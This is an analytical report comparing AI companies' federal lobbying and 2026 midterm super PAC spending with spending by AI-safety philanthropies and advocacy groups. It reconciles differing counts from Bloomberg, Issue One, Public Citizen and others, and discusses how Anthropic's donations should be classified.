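| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 13.10 or 16.62 | 4.13 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 or 10.1 | — | 3 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | — | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | — | 1.6 | 1.97 |

Issue One's 2025 figure for Alphabet is 27% higher than Bloomberg's. Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, according to Fortune, so one analysis may have included a subsidiary that the other omitted.

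Meta's lobbying spending has roughly levelled off. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, which brings Meta to about $19 million for the year so far. At that rate it would finish slightly below its 2025 record. Lobbying spending by companies that mainly sell AI is growing much faster. OpenAI spent 74% as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, and Nvidia's spending in 2025 was almost eight times its 2024 figure of $640,000.

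Sources differ on how fast AI companies' lobbying budgets are growing. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million.

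Double counting could explain the gap. When a company hires a lobbying firm, the firm reports its fee, and the company is supposed to include that fee in its own total. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* covers lobbying on all subjects. In 2025, firms reported $2.81 billion in fees, and organisations lobbying for themselves reported $3.34 billion. Adding the two gives $6.16 billion, which overstates the total by 16% compared with the $5.33 billion LegiList gets by using the larger figure for each organisation.

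The $105 million total for 11 companies is less sensitive to such choices. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives almost the same sum for the industry. Issue One's analysis of 2026 covers a different set of 11 companies, which leaves out Amazon, the second-largest spender in 2025. Those companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million from January to June. The analysis's subheading wrongly assigns that total to April through June, which makes the rate of spending look twice as high as it was.

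### Attempts to isolate AI lobbying

The reports don't separate AI from other subjects, so researchers search the descriptions of lobbying for AI-related keywords. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* used this method to estimate that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. It counted all the income on every report that contained a keyword, so if a client paid a firm $100,000 to lobby on taxes, trade and AI, the total included the full amount.

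The keywords included "internet of things", "smart glasses" and "autonomous car", which have little to do with the systems that safety-aligned funders worry about. These choices make the estimate too high. But the estimate also excludes lobbying by companies' own staff, and it can't include advice that the law doesn't treat as lobbying. For example, the lobbying firm Forbes Tate works with TurbineOne, a defence company, on how to talk about AI, but Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

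Not all of the $130 million came from the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million, and the main association of American songwriters and music publishers spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did. Both groups want to protect copyright from AI companies, so on that issue, at least, their spending should be counted as support for tighter rules.

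Another approach is to count lobbyists. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House records for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 people who had lobbied on at least one of these during 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. This method gives the same weight to a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on hospital payments as to one who worked only on AI.

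They also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, because one lobbyist may work for many clients. Of 6,110 pairings, 82% involved companies or their trade groups, and the rest involved unions, universities and advocacy organisations. This is good evidence that officials hear about AI mostly from business. It is weaker evidence about the AI industry, since the clients with the most lobbyists include Walmart, the American Hospital Association and an association of electric utilities. Some of those clients buy AI and may disagree with the companies that sell it.

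An online commenter, Argyll, doubted that so many lobbyists were already working on AI by the time GPT-4 came out, and suspected that everyone had just started adding the term to their reports in 2023. That could explain part of the increase, though perhaps not most of it, because mentions of data centres grew even faster and that phrase was not new. Tanglis and O'Grady think that keyword searches also miss some lobbying. For instance, a report that mentions only "energy infrastructure" may be about power for data centres.

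Cain Hillier ran into the same difficulty with Senate records in *Feeling the Elephant*. Hillier, then at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, downloaded the quarterly reports and tried to sort them by AI issue. One report shows that Microsoft paid a Washington firm $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024. The firm's lobbyists covered emerging technologies, AI, cloud computing, supply chains, online platforms' liability, privacy and government surveillance, and separate sections of the report list antitrust and patents. Dividing the fee equally among those nine subjects would assign about $6,700 to AI, but the true amount could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly the whole fee.

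Hillier did not count the irrelevant keyword matches, but he reported that nearly all the matches for federal preemption (national law that overrides state rules) were irrelevant. Preemption became a prominent AI issue only in mid-2025, and most of the earlier reports that mentioned it were about banks and other financial institutions. "Safety" was also ambiguous, because it could mean protecting children from harmful content or preventing an AI system from pursuing the wrong goals. He left out general mentions of antitrust because they would have overwhelmed the other results.

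He still concluded that large technology companies "flood the zone" with information for congressional staff. The volume of reports supports this conclusion, but we can't tell from it what share of the lobbying concerned AI.

### Two popular ratios and some alternatives

The table compares several philanthropic figures for 2025 with company lobbying. The $14 million for direct advocacy and the $85 million for all AI policy work are rough estimates from earlier sections.

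| Philanthropic side | Company side | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| $310,000 of lobbying by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $105 million of lobbying by 11 companies | 1 to 340 |
| $310,000 of lobbying by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $2.99 million of lobbying by OpenAI | 1 to 10 |
| $14 million for direct advocacy | $105 million of lobbying by 11 companies | 1 to 7.5 |
| $85 million for AI policy work | $105 million of lobbying by 11 companies | 1 to 1.2 |
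| $400 million of AI safety grants from Coefficient | $105 million of lobbying by 11 companies | 3.8 to 1 |

The ratio of 1 to 340 compares one small organisation's spending on AI with 11 companies' lobbying on all issues. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft account for nearly two-thirds of the $105 million by Bloomberg's count, and all four have large businesses that depend on laws unrelated to AI. Comparing the same organisation with OpenAI alone, which lobbies mostly because of AI, gives a ratio of about 1 to 10.

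The Action Fund also may not be the largest AI safety lobbying group, though the writer who made the comparison believed it was. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in one quarterly filing. If it spent at that rate throughout 2025, its total was $920,000, about three times the Action Fund's. Its agenda may be broader than catastrophic risk, but Coefficient funds it and most people would put it on the same side as the Action Fund. The Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's group, spent about $152,000 in the first half of 2025 before it closed, according to Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying reports.

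With these assumptions, the three groups spent about $1.4 million, which changes the ratio from the most quoted figure of 1 to 340 to about 1 to 76. If a quarter of the companies' lobbying concerned AI, a share used here only as an illustration, the ratio would be 1 to 19, and industry would still be far ahead.

The ratio of 3.8 to 1 has the opposite flaw. Coefficient's $400 million covers every kind of AI safety grant, including $157 million for technical research, while the companies' figure covers only lobbying. Companies also do safety research and pay for training and conferences, so a comparison that includes Redwood Research's experiments should also include the safety teams at Google and OpenAI. In addition, the $400 million is a total of commitments, many of them for several years, whereas the lobbying total is a single year's spending. Spreading the grants over two years would alone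 cut the ratio to about 1.9 to 1.

For direct advocacy, the comparison depends mainly on how much of the companies' $105 million in lobbying was about AI. If the share was more than 13%, the companies outspent the safety groups, whose direct advocacy is estimated at about $14 million. That seems very likely for 2025, when Congress and the White House were deciding on chip exports, data centres and state AI laws. But the $14 million is a guess. The estimated range was 1% to 15% of the field's funding, or roughly $6 million to $85 million, so the break-even share could be anywhere from 5% to 81%.

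### What a matched comparison would include

A fair comparison would cover the same activities, period and subject on both sides. In an online discussion of his posts about AI advocacy, Green-Lowe described much of what this would require. He had contrasted 299 corporate lobbyists with the few people working for safety groups. A commenter objected that outside lobbyists often have many clients, and said that several at one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024.

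Green-Lowe agreed that the number of lobbyists was a poor measure of influence. He would rather have compared total spending on government relations staff, outside lobbyists, advertising, public relations, social media and campaign donations. He didn't have those figures for technology companies, though he was confident that industry's total was much higher.

Leaving aside elections, where AI developers and investors had given over $180 million before the 2026 midterms according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the main activities would line up like this:

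| Activity | Company money to count | Philanthropic money to count |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | The AI share of companies' reported totals | Lobbying by safety groups and other nonprofits |
| Work through associations | The AI share of groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Grants to coalitions that press for AI rules |
| Public communication | Public relations and advertising about AI policy | Campaigns, videos and journalism about AI |
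| Policy research | Policy staff, and grants to think tanks and universities | Grants to think tanks and academic governance centres |
| Technical safety work | Companies' safety teams and research grants | Grants to groups such as Redwood Research |

Only the first row has close to complete records, and even there the AI share is an estimate. Associations file their own lobbying reports. The Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists who mentioned AI in 2025, more than any company, but it represents businesses of every kind. Adding its whole budget to the AI industry's total would include unrelated lobbying on taxes and labour law.

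Little of companies' other spending on AI policy appears in public records. Companies don't publish what they spend on public relations for AI policy. Some lobbying is also missing from the federal reports because it happens in state capitals or before bodies that the reports don't cover. Tanglis and O'Grady describe a consulting firm, run by a former chair of the federal energy regulator, that represents data centre companies in meetings about the rules of an electricity market serving 13 states. That work may greatly affect the cost of running AI, but it won't appear in lobbying data.

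Access to officials can also cost almost nothing. Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump several times in 2025, and the administration later relaxed limits on selling AI chips to China. Issue One presents such policy wins as a return on lobbying, but the meetings may have mattered more than the $4.95 million, and neither analysis can separate their effects.

Philanthropic spending is better documented, but the figures also need adjusting. The total should cover a single year, leave out work aimed at other countries if the company figures cover only the United States, and include funders such as Ford and MacArthur. It should also include donors who favour light regulation, or the comparison should be labelled as covering only supporters of stricter rules.

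Anthropic has helped to fund Public First Action's campaign for AI safeguards, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Counting all of Anthropic's spending as opposition to regulation would therefore be wrong. Where its money belongs in a tally depends on whether the comparison is between companies and philanthropies or between opponents and supporters of regulation.

### The EU register as a check

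The EU Transparency Register seems to avoid some of these problems. It covers both companies and nonprofits that try to influence the EU's institutions, and it defines lobbying much more broadly than US law does. Under the 2021 agreement that governs the register, campaigns, position papers and research can all count if their purpose is to influence EU policy. A think tank report that wouldn't count as lobbying under US law could therefore count in the EU, which brings the register closer to a middle count.

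The two kinds of organisation declare different kinds of figures. A company estimates its yearly lobbying costs and picks a range, while a nonprofit that doesn't represent commercial interests declares its total budget and main sources of funding. A nonprofit with a €5 million budget may spend nearly all of it on influencing EU law, or almost none. The company's range, like its US total, covers lobbying on every subject, not only AI.

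The register can still support a limited test. A nonprofit can't spend more on lobbying than its whole budget, so the safety groups' combined budgets are an upper limit on their lobbying spending. If that limit were below the AI part of the companies' declared costs, industry would clearly be spending more in Brussels. If it were higher, the test would be inconclusive, because the budgets include other work. The test also requires knowing how much of the companies' declared costs went to AI, which the register doesn't show.

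The register is more useful than US lobbying reports for tracing donors, because nonprofits of this kind have to name any contributor that supplies more than 10% of their budget, if the gift is above €10,000.

### The best case for each claim

The claim that industry outspends safety groups is strongest for federal lobbying in the legal sense, and it holds even without counting the whole $105 million. OpenAI and Nvidia alone reported $7.9 million for 2025, nearly six times the estimated $1.4 million for the three safety groups. Both companies depend on AI, so counting only their AI lobbying would reduce their totals much less than it would reduce Meta's. The $1.4 million leaves out several smaller safety groups, but even if those groups spent another $1.4 million, the two companies would still have spent almost three times as much. Adding the AI lobbying of Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft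 would widen the gap.

The claim that philanthropy rivals industry is stronger when the comparison includes policy work beyond lobbying. The rough estimate for AI policy grants in 2025 is $40 million to $170 million. If a third of the 11 companies' lobbying spending concerned AI, that would be $35 million, less than the low end of that range. Officials also rely on think tanks and fellows for expertise, and safety-aligned donors have funded a good deal of both. The commenter who questioned Green-Lowe's headcount thought that company teams working specifically on the most advanced AI were closer in size to the safety groups than the headline numbers indicate, though he warned that his impression might be out of date.

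This case depends on comparing philanthropists' spending on research and communication with companies' spending on lobbying alone, because the companies' own research and communication spending is mostly secret. The 11 companies would match even the top of the philanthropic range if they spent another $135 million, or about $12 million each, on policy staff, public relations and grants to think tanks. That would not be surprising for firms of their size. An even narrower and safer claim is that philanthropists may well be the main source of money for independent policy research on catastrophic risks from AI, a subject that few companies would pay outsiders to study with a view to regulating them.

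## How does election spending change the comparison?

In the 2026 midterm elections, groups that want stricter AI rules appear to have outspent the main group that opposes such rules, whereas opponents spend more on federal lobbying. None of this election money legally counts as philanthropy. Donors can't deduct gifts to a super PAC, and Good Ventures and the think tanks it funds couldn't have contributed because they are charities.

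Political gifts are still relevant to the comparison because many of the same people give to both philanthropy and politics. Dario Amodei, who has pledged most of his Anthropic shares to charity, also gave $1 million to a super PAC that backs AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Curi's count of safety donors includes Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's largest grantees. There is good reason to look at both kinds of gift when asking what these people spend to influence government, provided the totals stay separate.

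Even so, much of the election money pays for messages that have nothing to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes ads from both sides that praise or attack candidates over their attitude to Trump, depending on the audience.

### The main groups

The super PAC Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

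Public First, set up months later to oppose Leading the Future, has a similar structure. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), funds one super PAC for each party and a third that supports both. Guardrails Alliance, the group backed by tech workers, is smaller and more confrontational. By mid-October it had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Some Democrats complained that its attacks on fellow Democrats could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

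The two big networks, Public First and Leading the Future, fought mainly over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put Public First's spending for him at about $15 million and Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million. He lost the June primary. The totals differ even for this one race. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted $21.3 million from the two networks, while *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (InternetUA, 2026), citing Bloomberg, put spending by both sides at more than $29 million, perhaps because that figure included other groups.

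### Five counts of the midterms

Sledge's analysis covered only the two networks. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) added those networks' general election spending. The other counts cover different groups or measure something other than spending.

| Date (2026) | Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 29 September | Campaign Legal Center | Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups |
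| 14 October | Curi | $48 million | Spending on candidates by safety groups and individual donors |
| 16 October | Hashim and Irwin | $28.4 million | Spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates |
| 30 October | The Intercept | $59.2 million | Spending by both networks: $50.7 million in primaries, $8.5 million in the general election |
| 5 November | Stan | $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |

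The last figure, $79 million, comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Her *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together, $170 million of it from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The match suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both figures come from White. The $79 million exceeds The Intercept's total by about $20 million, probably because it includes the last days of the campaign and groups outside the two networks. One such group, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million of spending on the safety side.

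Counts of spending on congressional races all leave out state elections. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a PAC backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas alone. In July, *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, put spending by groups linked to Anthropic, Meta and Brockman above $65 million. A month later, KERA News (2026) cited a count of $43.3 million, limited to AI-focused super PACs and congressional races. The omission of state elections may help explain why the later figure is lower.

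These counts all predate the post-election reports that super PACs had to file by 3 December. One of those reports, the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) from MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, covers 15 October to 23 November. The new reports should change the totals for money raised more than those for money spent, because super PACs disclose large advertising purchases within days but name their donors only in periodic reports. On 1 December, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) showed $2.51 million spent and no money raised by Building the Future, a new super PAC in Leading the Future's network. Building the Future's latest report ended on 30 September.

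### Pledged, raised, spent and kept

Estimates of Leading the Future's size depend heavily on whether they count planned spending or money received. In February it planned to spend $125 million during the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Koltai gives the same $125 million as money received, which is very hard to reconcile with the other figures. Leading the Future (2026) reported receipts of $50.3 million by the end of 2025, and 金融界 put the total at nearly $76 million by the end of June.

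The Chinese article also lists the main gifts: $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from its two founders, $25 million from Brockman and his wife, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. These add up to $100.1 million, well above the article's own total. If the firm's $50 million already includes the founders' $25 million, the sum falls to $75.1 million, which matches the figure on the tracker run by White's newsletter, Citation Needed. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September, after Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. About $75 million is therefore the best figure for what it had raised by the end of September.

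Payments within the network can also inflate the total. Koltai found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, but $40 million of that went to Think Big and American Mission. Adding those groups' spending to the $52 million would count much of it twice.

Public First Action's fundraising is harder to check because the group doesn't have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's own total at the end of June, including $20 million raised in the previous ten days. Another $20 million from Anthropic in July would bring the total above $100 million. Filings by the group's three super PACs show only $24.3 million from Public First Action.

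| Measure | Leading the Future | Safety side | Larger |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Announced in February 2026 | $125 million planned | $20 million from Anthropic | Leading the Future |
| Raised | About $75 million | Over $100 million by Public First Action, plus $11.7 million by Guardrails | Safety side |
| Spent by mid-October | $28.4 million | $48 million | Safety side |
| Left at the end | Just over $20 million | Not published | Unknown |

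The second row compares Leading the Future's filings with a total that Public First Action announced itself. If the safety side's total included only the $24.3 million in the filings and everything Guardrails says it raised, it would be $36 million, and Leading the Future would be ahead.

The safety side's lead in spending is more robust. Curi's $48 million may include money that Guardrails had raised but not yet spent, but subtracting all $11.7 million would still leave $36.3 million, against Leading the Future's $28.4 million. The safety side would also lead without the Bores race, by about $33 million to $20 million.

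The two sides are closer in a rough post-election split. Leading the Future had spent about $4.65 million in the month before mid-October. If all of that went to the general election, it had spent about $24 million on primaries. Stan put its general election total at about $10 million, which brings its overall spending to $34 million. That leaves $45 million of the $79 million for everyone else. The safety side would lose its lead if more than about $5.5 million of that $45 million came from other opponents of strict regulation.

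The row for cash on hand is the least certain. Sledge's analysis, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), put the cash held by Leading the Future's network at $34 million shortly before the election. The network's later spending was too small to explain a drop from there to its final balance of $20 million. The two figures may cover different committees or dates.

Money that a group hasn't spent can still influence politicians. Jacob Eliosoff, the crypto fund manager, told Curi he was worried that politicians would keep quiet if a rich group might attack them. If he is right, a group's $100 million launch could influence candidates who never faced a hostile ad, and counting only what the group spent would understate its effect.

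### Is Anthropic's gift industry money?

Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action in February. A second gift in July brought the total to $40 million. The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of the industry because the company has a financial stake in how the government regulates AI. Counts that sort groups by the policies they support put Public First Action on the safety side, regardless of who funds it.

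Both classifications are reasonable. Anthropic expects to profit from AI, but it has also called for governments to be able to block dangerous models, including its own, and it funds a group that opposes OpenAI's president and investors. The $40 million should count as industry money when comparing companies with philanthropists, but not when comparing supporters and opponents of regulation.

It is also doubtful whether the gifts are election money. Bloomberg Government's headline described the first as a pledge to candidates, while Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called the recipient a lobbying organisation. According to Anthropic (2026), both gifts are only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

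The table applies each treatment to the money raised. The safety side starts with $112 million, which is Public First Action's $100 million plus Guardrails' $11.7 million.

| Treatment of Anthropic's money | Leading the Future, plus anything moved | Public First Action and Guardrails |
|---|---:|---:|
| All of it stays on the safety side | $75 million | $112 million |
| First $20 million moves | $95 million | $92 million |
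| Both gifts move | $115 million | $72 million |
| Both gifts and staff donations move | $117 million | $70 million |
| Both gifts left out as non-election money | $75 million | $72 million |

Moving only the first gift erases the safety side's lead. Leaving out both gifts makes the sides almost equal, but probably understates how much the gifts help Public First Action's election work. Anthropic's money can pay for public campaigns that other donors would otherwise have had to fund. It also helps the group comply with the rule that elections can't be a 501(c)(4)'s primary purpose. If the rule limits election spending to less than half of the total, as lawyers often assume, the group must spend at least a dollar on other work for each dollar it sends to super PACs. $40 million is more than enough to match the $24.3 million it sent.

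Donations from Anthropic's staff make little difference to the comparison. Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million, according to Bloomberg's reporting as relayed by InternetUA. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, found that some outlets reported $1.26 million instead. The smaller figure may exclude Amodei, because subtracting his $1 million from the larger one leaves about $1.2 million. The company's own PAC is also likely to stay small, since Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees can each give it at most $5,000 a year.

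The same rule has a much larger effect on OpenAI's side. OpenAI has described Brockman's political giving as personal. If donations by AI company staff don't count as industry money, his and his wife's $25 million must be subtracted from Leading the Future's $75 million. Industry money would then total $90 million, with $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders and $40 million from Anthropic. Counting Amodei's gift as corporate and Brockman's as personal, or the reverse, would be hard to defend.

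In a comparison of money spent on candidates, Anthropic's $40 million shouldn't be moved from the safety side to the industry side. If Public First Action respected the conditions, none of it is in Curi's $48 million for the safety side. That figure could include donations from Anthropic's staff, and moving their $2.2 million would leave $45.8 million for the safety side and $30.6 million for the industry. Curi also counts gifts from researchers at other companies, such as OpenAI's Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, but doesn't give their total. The two sides would be equal only if the amount moved, including the $2.2 million, reached $9.8 million.

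The Intercept goes further and treats both networks as arms of the AI industry, with combined spending of $59.2 million. If Leading the Future accounted for $28.4 million of that, Public First spent about $31 million. Moving Public First's share out of Curi's safety-side total would leave about $17 million for safety, against $59 million for the industry.

Excluding Anthropic would also lower the Campaign Legal Center's larger total, from $180 million to about $140 million. Leading the Future's receipts account for $75 million of the remainder. Meta's PACs for state races and gifts to nonprofits could account for much of the other $65 million.

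### Are safety advocates still heavily outspent?

Industry does not always heavily outspend safety advocates, at least if Public First counts as one of them. It seemed to in February 2026, when Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million, about six times Anthropic's first gift to the safety side. But by mid-October the safety side had spent roughly 1.7 times as much as Leading the Future on candidates.

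Announced budgets were a poor guide to actual spending. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) described another campaign, a $100 million effort by a group called the Innovation Council. Together with Leading the Future's planned $125 million, that would give the opponents of strict regulation $225 million, nearly three times what all AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

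The safety side's new advantage may not last. Hashim expects Leading the Future to regroup for 2028, and one large donor can shift the balance either way. Outspending an opponent also doesn't guarantee a win. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on Bores and still lost.

Election spending narrows industry's overall lead but probably doesn't erase it. If a third of the 11 technology companies' $105 million in lobbying concerned AI, and 2025's rates continued for the full two-year election cycle, industry would have spent $70 million on lobbying and safety groups about $28 million on direct advocacy, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Adding the mid-October election figures brings the totals to $98 million for industry and $76 million for the safety side, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. Keeping the other assumptions, the safety side would have spent more only if AI made up less than about 23%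 of the companies' lobbying.
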